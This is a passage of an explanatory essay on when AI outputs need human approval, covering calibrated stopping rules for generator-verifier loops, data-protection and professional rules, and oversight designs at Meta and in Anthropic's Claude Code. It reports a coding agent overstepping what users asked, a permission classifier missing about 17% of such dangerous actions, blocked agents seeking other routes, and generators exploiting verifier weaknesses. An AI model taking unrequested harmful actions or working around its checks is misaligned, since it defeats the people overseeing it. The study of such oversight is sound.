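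The method treats the generator and verifier as black boxes. The score doesn't have to be a probability, or even a good guide to quality, since the experts' judgments show how well a rule based on it performs. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) explains that this caution is necessary because a generator that adapts to the verifier's feedback can find drafts that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A verifier that is reliable on single drafts can therefore let more bad ones through as the loop continues.

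### Why a stricter score need not reduce errors

A higher passing score does not always mean fewer errors. Cho and Sun show this with an example of three tasks and three attempts, which the next table recasts as quotes. The first and third drafts of each quote are right and the second is wrong.

| Quote | Score of first draft (right) | Score of second draft (wrong) | Score of third draft (right) |
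| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a passing score of 0.25, the seller releases A's first draft, B's second and C's third, and one of the three quotes is wrong. When the seller raises the passing score to 0.50, A's correct first draft no longer passes. The generator revises it into a wrong draft with a higher score, so two of the three quotes are wrong. At 0.75, all three quotes reach their third draft and none is wrong. The automation rate is 100% at all three settings, so the seller couldn't detect the errors from that rate or from the scores.

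The example is contrived, but it shows that in a loop the threshold also changes which draft goes out. Allowing more attempts can likewise raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether the extra drafts that pass are better or worse than the earlier ones. A company therefore can't test one rule and assume all stricter ones are safe.

### Paying for many tests

Testing 30 rules also raises the chance of wrongly approving one. If ten rules had a true error rate of exactly 5% and the seller tested each separately at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly approving at least one could be as high as 40% with independent tests. A seller that then picks the approved rule that automates the most work may well pick one that passed by chance.

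Cho and Sun use a weighted Holm correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong approval among the rules, using weights that are set in advance and add up to one. The seller tests the rules in order of p-value divided by weight, starting with the lowest. With ten equally weighted rules, the first needs a p-value of 0.5% or less, which takes 104 error-free judgments instead of 59. If it passes, the remaining nine share the 5%, so the second needs 102. The requirement keeps falling until the tenth rule, which needs only 59, but the procedure stops at the first rule that fails. The correction doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so it works even though one judgment counts towards several rules.

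The weights needn't be equal. Cho and Sun give a third of the total weight to the rules that allow the full number of attempts, because those rules automate the most work at any given passing score. The company has to set the weights before the pilot, since otherwise it could favour whichever rule happened to look good in the results.

With the correction, the seller can use the same judgments to approve rules and to choose among them. Cho and Sun prove that, for any number of judgments, the chosen rule's error rate stays within the tolerance with at least the stated confidence. If there are too few judgments, the seller usually automates nothing.

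### How many judgments it takes

The 59 judgments are enough only if the sample contains no errors, and even good rules produce some. The seller's bounded path releases two wrong drafts in 80, a rate of 2.5%, which is half the tolerance. Even so, a sample of 59 drafts from this path would be error-free only about 22% of the time. The seller needs a larger sample to have a good chance of approving a rule that meets the tolerance. The next table gives approximate sample sizes for testing a single rule at 5% tolerance and 95% confidence.

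| True error rate | Distance below 5% | Judgments for a 90% chance of approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4 points | About 150 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 points | About 500 |
| 4% | 1 point | About 3,700 |

Cho and Sun call this distance the quality margin and show that the number of judgments needed grows with its inverse square. Half the margin requires roughly four times the judgments, because the random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. In a simulation with a 10% tolerance, they needed 600 judgments to reach a target automation rate reliably when the margin was five points, and 16,300 when it was one point.

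They also prove that no procedure can do better than the inverse square. Suppose two companies' AIs produce identical drafts with identical scores, but the error rate is just below the tolerance by one company's experts' standards and just above it by the other's. Running the AI more times wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because only the experts' judgments differ. A seller can use its logs to learn how often drafts pass, but not how often the passing drafts are wrong.

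Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires comparatively few extra judgments. If none are wrong, the minimum rises from 59 to 90. A seller that finds the pilot too expensive will usually gain more by improving the AI than by accepting less confidence, because a lower error rate widens the margin between that rate and the tolerance. Relaxing the tolerance also widens the margin, but then more wrong quotes may reach customers.

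### The method on financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. One question asks for the growth in a division's service sales in the year when its product sales were highest. The AI has to pick the right division, find the year, avoid the cost figures in the same table, and calculate the change from the year before.

The generator was GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off, and the verifier was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. Cho and Sun ran all ten attempts on each question regardless of the scores, to compare different rules on the same answers. This produced 84,950 answers to 8,495 questions. They set aside 1,000 questions for the final check and used the rest for calibration, with a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence.

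Revision helped a lot at first. On the calibration questions, 53.6% of first answers, 78.3% of second answers and 88.7% of tenth answers were right. But a company that released the tenth answer to every question would still have been wrong 11.3% of the time, over twice the tolerance.

They also tested an alternative that needs no experts, which releases an answer after the verifier gives several high scores in a row. The next table compares it with the calibrated method, with results averaged over 30 repetitions.

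| How the company decides | Automation rate | Released-output error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.30% | 0% |
| Calibrated on 1,000 judgments | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Calibrated on 3,000 judgments | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Calibrated on 5,000 judgments | 24.17% | 1.20% |

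The simple rules either exceeded the 5% limit or automated almost nothing. With calibration, average automation rose from 2.50% with 1,000 judgments to 24.17% with 5,000, while errors stayed around 1.20%. The average rose because more repetitions approved the same rule, which releases the first answer with a perfect score within ten attempts and automated 25% of the questions. With 1,000 judgments, three of the 30 repetitions approved this rule and the other 27 approved none. With 5,000 judgments, 29 of the 30 approved it. The extra judgments did not improve the AI itself.

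The error rate stayed at 1.20% because the same rule produced the same three wrong answers each time on the same 250 questions, a quarter of the 1,000 final questions. This is still good evidence that the rule meets a 5% limit, but it comes from one set of 250 answers rather than from many separate checks.

Five thousand judgments is a lot for automating a quarter of the work, and many of them went to testing rules that had no chance. The two lower passing scores let most answers through, so only about 110 to 130 of every 1,000 judgments concerned the winning rule. A company that chose this rule beforehand and tested nothing else could expect to approve it with about 130 judgments if its true error rate is 1.2%, or about 250 if it is 2%. It would have to choose the rule without looking at the pilot's results, perhaps after a small trial on other tasks. Cho and Sun's procedure is worth the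 extra judgments mainly when nobody knows which rule to try.

On 1,676 harder questions, most with three or more steps of calculation, 800 judgments weren't enough to approve any rule at a 5% tolerance in any repetition. Yet the rule with a perfect score and ten attempts was wrong on 1.48% of the calibration questions. At a 10% tolerance, it passed in 22 of the 30 repetitions, and average automation was 10.63%. The AI was the same at both tolerances, but at 5% the company didn't have enough evidence to use it.

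The harder questions also show that extra attempts can raise or lower the error rate. With a passing score of 0.90, a second attempt raised automation from 32% to 63% but also raised the error rate from 13.5% to 14.4%. With a passing score of 1.00, two of the 32 answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with two of the 238 that passed later.

### Who the experts were

Cho and Sun graded the answers with a program, had an AI model check the grades against the original reports, and settled ambiguous cases themselves, without a panel of accountants. The review changed the grades of 45,275 answers, more than half the total, from wrong to right, and 190 from right to wrong. They also dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't determine reliably.

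That is a reasonable way to test the statistics, but it leaves out two problems the seller would face. First, two lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is acceptable, and the seller can't drop the contracts that are hard to judge. Second, any mistakes in the judgments make the guarantee less reliable. If the seller's expert overlooks half of the errors, a rule that passes at 5% could be wrong almost 10% of the time.

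### What a pilot can't cover

The guarantee holds for tasks like those in the pilot. If the seller ran its pilot in February, it knows little about the last week of the quarter, when customers ask for odder terms, or about a product that it launches in May. The guarantee also requires that the generator, the verifier and the way they run stay the same. A newer model may be better, but the pilot's judgments don't prove it, so strictly the seller has to repeat the pilot each time it changes models. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise tests a policy for escalating clinical audits only after freezing it.

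Small changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of trials. But the questions came from the same source, so this was a milder change than a new product or a new kind of customer. An audit sample can reveal a larger shift, though only after some bad drafts have gone out.

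A pilot can miss rare cases even if nothing changes. If a contract like the one with the data-breach sentence turns up once in 500 drafts, a pilot of 59 drafts has an 89% chance of containing none. The seller can then approve the path before anyone has seen how the verifier scores such a contract.

An error rate also gives a typing error the same weight as an uncapped liability. Suppose the only mistake among the 80 drafts released one day is a contract with uncapped liability. The error rate is 1.25%, well within the tolerance. If five of the next day's 80 drafts are orders that misspell the customer's name, the rate is 6.25%, which is above the tolerance, although five short emails would correct the mistakes.

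The seller could count only the serious errors and set a much lower tolerance for them. With a tolerance of 0.1%, it would need 2,995 error-free judgments. At 80 drafts a day, that rate would still allow one contract with a serious error about every two and a half weeks, and each could cost $3 million. No pilot of a practical size can show that errors this expensive are rare enough. For liability terms, the seller has to rely on the written limit or on a lawyer, and use error rates for mistakes it can afford to make occasionally. The tolerance for those mistakes should depend on what each kind costs compared with a review.

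### Calibrating each category separately

A single error rate can also hide a bad category. Suppose the 80 released drafts are 76 quotes, of which 1% are wrong, and four contracts on the customer's own template, of which 40% are wrong. The overall rate is just under 3%, so the path meets the 5% limit despite the high error rate on contracts. If the mix changes to 70 quotes and ten contracts, the overall rate rises to 5.9%, even though the AI handles each kind as well as before.

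*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that, after a moderate shift in the mix of groups, a single threshold broke the error limit for at least one group in 47% of trials. More data wouldn't have fixed this, because the threshold controls the average error and the limit applies to each group. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category and subcategory, with a stricter test for each so that all the guarantees hold at the same time.

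Separate thresholds require many more judgments. If the seller divides its drafts into five categories and wants 95% confidence in all five at once, each category must pass at 99% confidence. That takes 90 error-free judgments per category, or 450 in total, compared with 59 for a single test. The seller can collect 90 quote drafts in a couple of days.

Rarer categories take longer to measure, and they tend to be the ones that worry the lawyers. If the seller gets four contracts a day on customers' templates, 90 judgments take more than a month, and the category will fail anyway if its error rate is near 40%. Contracts with changes to the data-protection terms might arrive once a month, so 90 would take seven and a half years. The seller could get a result sooner by merging them with a larger category, but the average would again hide the errors in these contracts.

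## A qualified person should approve every consequential output

On the third view, the seller needn't try to calibrate for such rare contracts, because a lawyer should read each one. The view is also that a qualified person should approve every output with serious consequences for somebody, even if the AI's measured error rate is low.

A German case shows what worries supporters of this view. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose the factors it used or their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Those clients generally couldn't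 have explained the score either, because they didn't know the factors or weights.

Suppose SCHUFA could have proved that its scores were wrong for only 1% of applicants. That would have reassured the lender, but not a woman who believed she was in the 1%. She needed someone who would listen to her, could set the score aside if she was right, and would be accountable for the decision. A lower error rate reduces the number of people in her position without giving the rest anyone to appeal to.

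Being able to depart from the rules matters in sales too. The seller's director answered the request for 32% off by offering 25% for one year, a compromise that wasn't in any table.

A company may require approval because of the law, the duties of a profession, or its own liability for mistakes. These reasons apply to different outputs. A law about firing employees, for example, is no reason to have a lawyer read every sales quote.

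### What the law requires, and for whom

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the individual, authorised by law, or made with the individual's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It therefore needs somebody available to reconsider decisions, but that person needn't approve each one in advance.

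SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score. But the German court had found that banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with low scores. The EU court held that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise companies could escape Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but similar reasoning could apply to a manager who rejects nearly every job applicant with a low score, so the manager's click wouldn't necessarily make the rejection a human decision.

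The UK has since relaxed its version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law, with the main changes in force since 5 February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

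The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that phrase in draft guidance. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer counts as meaningfully involved only if she:

- assesses the decision before it takes effect
- has the authority to change it
- understands the system's limitations
- considers the relevant data

A qualified person has to approve every consequential output, so spot checks aren't enough. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance is still under consultation and will inform a statutory code.

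The draft also distinguishes between applying a rule and judging a person. A program that rejects payment cards a shop has already decided not to accept isn't making a decision of its own, but a program that analyses somebody's rental history and refuses them a lease is making one. Under this test, a company has a much easier time if it writes down its limits and has software apply them than if it lets a model assess each individual.

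Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article is often described as a requirement for human approval, but it requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must then confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

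These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses just mentioned and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

California's legislature went further for employees in 2026 when it passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would prohibit employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and would require a person to review the case if an employer relies primarily on such a system, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) adds that the reviewer would have to corroborate the decision and that employees could ask to see the data behind it. When CDF Labor Law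 described the bill on 3 September, it was awaiting the governor's signature and would take effect on 1 July 2027 if he signed it.

Most quotes and contracts between businesses fall outside these rules. The EU and UK provisions on automated decisions protect individuals, and the customer for the seller's $60,000 product is usually a company. A quote may contain the buyer's name and email address, but it isn't a decision about that person. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include ordinary sales contracts, and SB 947 covers only employees.

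The rules could still apply to the seller in a few cases. A self-employed consultant is an individual, so if the AI judges her payment history and refuses her credit, that may well be a significant decision about her. The seller's staff are individuals too, so if a salesperson's discounts cluster just below the 20% limit, an AI shouldn't discipline him for it by itself.

### What lawyers owe their clients

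Professional duties bind particular people, whatever the type of customer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how US lawyers' existing duties apply when they use generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers, but most states follow the association's model.

According to the opinion, lawyers may not leave AI alone to give clients legal advice, negotiate their claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgment. They must also check AI-written court filings, including the citations, before submitting them. For other tasks, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already read a smaller set, compared it with the AI's summaries and found them accurate.

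That example is close to the view that measured error rates should determine which outputs need a specialist's approval. The association accepts testing as a substitute for reading for reporting what a contract contains, but not for deciding what the client should do. This is less strict than Anthropic's product page for its legal tool, which says licensed attorneys should review every output.

The duty covers fewer of the seller's drafts than one might expect. The seller's lawyer exercised her judgment when she approved the standard text, and a program that copies it into a $54,000 order isn't giving legal advice. The data-breach contract is different because somebody has to decide whether the confidentiality carve-out already covers the customer's sentence, and what to offer instead. An AI may suggest a separate cap of three years' fees, but a lawyer has to decide whether that is right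 for this customer. The duty doesn't apply to the sales director's decisions on discounts, since she isn't acting as a lawyer.

A playbook with approved fallbacks falls between the two. If the lawyer has approved a cap of 18 months' fees for a certain kind of deal, and the AI offers exactly that, she has arguably made the decision already. If the AI trades a higher cap for a longer contract, it is weighing one term against another, and the lawyer should do that herself.

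### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on companies' liability for AI. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after they had travelled. The airline's web page ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

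The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The decision is much weaker support for having a person approve every output. An airline can't have an employee read each chatbot answer to avoid an occasional loss of C$650. A fixed check that compared the answer with the published policy might have caught the mistake more cheaply.

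Contracts can expose a seller to much more. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. So a seller can't count on escaping a bad contract by pointing out that no employee read it.

The seller also can't expect its AI supplier to pay. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers usually provide such software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Their contracts also tend to exclude lost profits and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid. If the seller paid $30,000 a year for its AI and a contract with uncapped liability cost it $3 million, it could recover at most 1% of the loss, and quite possibly nothing. The law firm recommends human review of material decisions and of any action with legal, financial or regulatory consequences, which, read literally,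 would include every order the seller sends.

Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* also places responsibility with the business but is more selective, advising companies to decide in advance which actions can proceed automatically, which need approval and which require escalation. Both firms sell legal advice to companies in this position, and neither presents evidence on how well human review prevents losses.

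A seller remains liable for a bad contract even if a lawyer approved it, but approval can make a mistake less likely and perhaps help the seller show that it took reasonable care. Liability is therefore usually a reason to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents, using error rates. The exception is a mistake that could ruin the seller or cost it several years' profit, because no practical pilot can show that such mistakes are rare enough.

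### When approval is only a signature

People can easily follow a rule requiring their approval without thinking about what they approve. In research on recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that most employers believed their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at applicants' scores and chose whom to advance. In practice, managers facing many applications often gave little or no attention to low-scoring candidates, who most needed a person to reconsider their case. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score, but looked properly at "green" candidates and only glanced at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

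More AI output makes this worse. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review can be real only while the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the time that reviewers have:

```
outputs per period × review time per output <= reviewer time available
```

Beyond that point, reviewers skip some outputs or skim them all. The number of errors they catch can still increase, which makes it hard to notice that they are catching a smaller share. Suppose the seller's AI writes ten wrong drafts a day and reviewers catch eight. Then its output doubles, and the reviewers start to skim and catch only half of the 20 wrong drafts. They now catch ten errors a day instead of eight, but miss ten instead of two.

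Naito cites research on patent examiners to support the link between time and quality. When promotions reduced the hours they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. He also shows why hiring may not keep up. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. He calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to places such as patent offices and courts, where anybody can submit as much as they like.

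The seller has more control, since it decides which drafts its AI may write, though not how many quotes customers request. It can still create the same problem by requiring a single lawyer to approve all 100 daily drafts, which leaves her less than five minutes for each, even if she does nothing else all day.

The seller's lawyer may also take the blame for mistakes she had little chance to prevent. If she misses the data-breach sentence, the records will name her as the approver, not the manager who gave her five minutes. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies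 then do harm because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

Supporters of human approval can answer that both objections are about bad working conditions. If a hospital assigned each surgeon 40 operations a day, its patients would still need surgeons. The seller should let its AI produce fewer drafts or hire more lawyers, and give those lawyers the authority to reject drafts. Naito similarly proposes capping the time reviewers spend each week, carrying unfinished work over to the next, and making bulk submission costly. Overload would then appear as a visible queue instead of being hidden by careless approvals. His simulation suggests that these measures would postpone overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, though its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements.

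The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it requires a company to pay for the reviewers or accept less output. A company that does neither would be better off without the approval step, which costs money and creates false confidence. The reply also doesn't fully answer Green, who wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. Experiments on reviewers' attention give some reason to doubt that a specialist will notice a mistake, even with ample time and authority.

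Even an imperfect reviewer, though, can hear a complaint and make an exception to a rule. She can often do this after the decision, as the UK's safeguards allow, if the company can still reverse it. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan can have the refusal reviewed. A seller doesn't have that chance after signing a contract with uncapped liability, so a reviewer has to approve the contract first.

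### What each ground takes off the bounded path

The next table applies the three grounds to the seller. An output in the middle column needs a person's approval, no matter how rarely the AI gets that kind of output wrong.

| Ground | Needs approval before release | Can stay on the bounded path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Rejecting job applicants, refusing credit to individuals, and disciplining or firing staff, where the law bars a fully automated decision | Ordinary quotes and contracts for companies |
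| Professional duty | Legal advice, court filings and newly negotiated legal terms | Orders that use only text a lawyer has approved |
| Liability | Commitments that the seller can't withdraw and that could cost more than it can bear | Commitments with an affordable worst case |

The legal requirements depend on the jurisdiction. In the UK, the seller can usually automate a credit refusal and offer a human review afterwards, unless the decision uses sensitive data. In the EU, the seller can automate the refusal only if one of the three exceptions applies.

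Of the three drafts from the first day, only the data-breach contract belongs in the middle column, because of both professional duty and liability. The 32% quote also goes to a person, but only because the seller's own table reserves that decision for the sales director. The $54,000 order can go straight to the customer, even though it commits the seller for a year. A company that considers every such commitment consequential would have to send all 100 drafts to its specialists, which none of the three grounds requires.

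## Release first and inspect afterwards

On the fourth view, outputs that the seller can take back should take effect as soon as an automated reviewer passes them. People should then check how they turned out, read a sample and watch the trends. Having a lawyer read a contract in advance makes most sense when nobody can take the contract back. A specialist who reads everything in advance spends most of her day on good drafts. Under this arrangement she reads fewer drafts, and when she finds a bad one she also corrects the rule or program that released it.

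### When release can come first

To release output before inspecting it, the seller has to be able to undo it. Engineers can usually restore the previous version of a program within minutes, though that doesn't bring back records the faulty version deleted or recall emails it sent. The seller can normally withdraw a quote until the customer accepts it, unless the seller promised to hold the price. Once both sides have signed a contract, the seller can change it only with the customer's consent, and a customer with uncapped rights to compensation has little reason to agree.

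The seller also has to limit how much can go wrong before anybody notices:

```
exposure = outputs released per day
           × days until someone stops the path
           × loss per output
```

Suppose the AI starts using last year's price list, and each quote comes out $600 too low. If 80 quotes go out each day and nobody notices for five days, the seller could lose $240,000. A limit on each quote wouldn't prevent this, because each quote is only slightly wrong. If the seller allowed only 20 quotes a day in the first week of a new price list, it could lose at most $60,000 in those five days.

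The seller has to find errors while it can still undo them. Unlike a program crash, a quote that is too low sets off no alarm, and the customer has little reason to report it. If customers typically accept within three days, an expert who checks a sample every morning can still withdraw some of the bad quotes, but one who checks once a month will usually be too late.

Someone must also have a switch that holds all new drafts, and permission to use it on suspicion alone, without calling a meeting.

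| Output | How the seller undoes it | How an error comes to light | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code change | Restores the previous version | Alarms, failed tests, user reports | Deleted data, messages already sent |
| Quote not yet accepted | Withdraws it and sends another | Usually only if somebody checks | An annoyed customer |
| Signed contract | Only with the customer's consent | Often only in a dispute | The full obligation, if the customer refuses |

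A company can sometimes make an output easier to undo. If the seller's order form becomes binding only when the seller countersigns, the AI can send the $54,000 order at once and the customer can sign it that afternoon. The seller can then check a sample of the day's orders before countersigning them the next morning.

Meta lets engineers clear a warning on a high-risk code change with either an expert's approval or a plan for rolling the change back safely. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes how a model scores changes by risk and the riskiest 5% get an extra reviewer. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 of these high-risk changes, the fraction whose final version scored below the high-risk line rose by 9.56% with the extra review, while review time rose by only 0.45%. The improvement is in the model's own risk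 score, so it may not mean fewer failures.

### Low-risk code changes at Meta

Many low-risk code changes at Meta now take effect without anyone reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR, which Meta built because AI was producing code faster than engineers could review it. Changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that engineers reviewed within 24 hours fell.

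Most AI-written changes go through four steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting controls, and any AI source that Meta hasn't approved for the path.
2. A model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. For trusted sources, the safest half of changes can continue. For other sources, only the safest fifth can.
3. A language model reads the change. Every part must belong to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10.
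4. The change waits for a set delay, during which an engineer can still reject it, and then takes effect.

A change that fails any check goes to a person. Changes written by engineers face a stricter risk limit, which by default admits only the safest 5%. If one passes, its author can release it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that also passes a further set of checks can skip even that review.

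RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and its changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. (The paper also claims a cut of over 330% in the time to close a change, which is impossible, since no duration can fall by more than 100%.)

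RADAR's low incident rates may partly reflect selection, because it handles changes that Meta already expected to be safe. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal, and an example in their paper suggests how large the selection effect could be. In the example, a risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if both groups get identical review.

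Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, and reports that safety didn't suffer. But it gives one incident rate for all the changes, without separating those made before the limit was relaxed from those made after. The incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk would be more useful, because those are the ones the new limit let through.

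The evidence from an earlier use of the same kind of score is similarly incomplete. Meta (2025) reported that it released more than 10,000 changes during a major partner event in 2024, when it would previously have frozen the code. It described the effect on production as minimal but gave no number.

### Product risk reviews at Meta

Meta has also applied automation to a less reversible kind of decision. Before it launches a feature, it reviews whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. People had done almost all of these assessments, but Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and requirements. The team would then confirm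 that it had met those requirements.

People would still review some projects, including ones with new risks, but the product team would decide when to ask for a review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta evaluates them on how quickly they launch. Being judged on speed gives a team a reason to call its project routine and avoid human review.

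Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues" and audited the automated decisions that people hadn't assessed. Its deputy chief privacy officer told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the report contained "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management in October 2025, citing automation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

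Meta's 2026 account puts more emphasis on people. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. He says Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year, with manual processes as the fallback. He doesn't say how many automated decisions the experts check or how often they find them wrong.

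These reviews only partly meet the conditions for releasing first. Meta can switch off a feature, but it can't recall private information that the feature has exposed. The harm also falls on users, who may not know it happened or what caused it. Auditors would need to look for that harm directly instead of waiting for Meta's own systems to fail.

### Permission requests in Anthropic's coding agent

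Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for approval before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that constant clicking led to approval fatigue. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead of the user.

In this design, when an action gets checked depends on what it could damage. The agent may read files freely. It may also edit files inside the project without a prior check, because version control records the changes for the user to review later. Other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier before they run unless a narrow rule already allows them, because some of these could permanently delete something.

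The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked.

| Stage | Harmless actions it blocked | Dangerous actions it allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The middle column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The last column comes from only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, so the 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

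An agent that is blocked by mistake usually needs one retry, since it looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. The seller could copy this rule by sending all of a customer's drafts to a person after three of them fail the checks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures, including an approval rate of 97%. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of them refused, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six testers refused a command that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that the classifier blocked alone, and 110 would still have passed.

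The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. An engineer responsible for a live database might look more carefully. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product. It nevertheless made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August, and on 22 October announced an extension to most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

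### Why released work goes unmeasured

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower the auto-mode percentage. The comparison also excludes harm in sessions that the pipeline missed.

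Statisticians call this problem selective labels. It arises when the decision about a case determines whether anybody learns the right answer. A bank, for example, has to lend to an applicant to find out whether they repay.

The software seller has the same problem. Its specialists review 20 drafts each day and find eight wrong. They don't see the 80 released drafts, so their records would look the same whether two or 12 of those were wrong. Complaints don't reliably reveal these errors either, because customers rarely report a price that is too low.

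More automation makes the problem worse. If the seller raises automatic approvals from 80 drafts a day to 90, it stops getting judgments on the extra ten, which would show whether the increase was a mistake. Retraining the verifier on the specialists' decisions doesn't help much, because those decisions cover only drafts that the system escalated. Nobody corrects the verifier when it gives a bad draft a high score.

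The seller therefore needs an audit sample in which every released draft has a known chance of selection, whatever its score. A program should pick the drafts after release, so that salespeople can't prepare the ones an expert will read. If the seller can't undo the release of a certain category of drafts, the program can instead hold a few of them at random before release. The expert learns just as much from these drafts and can stop the errors she finds.

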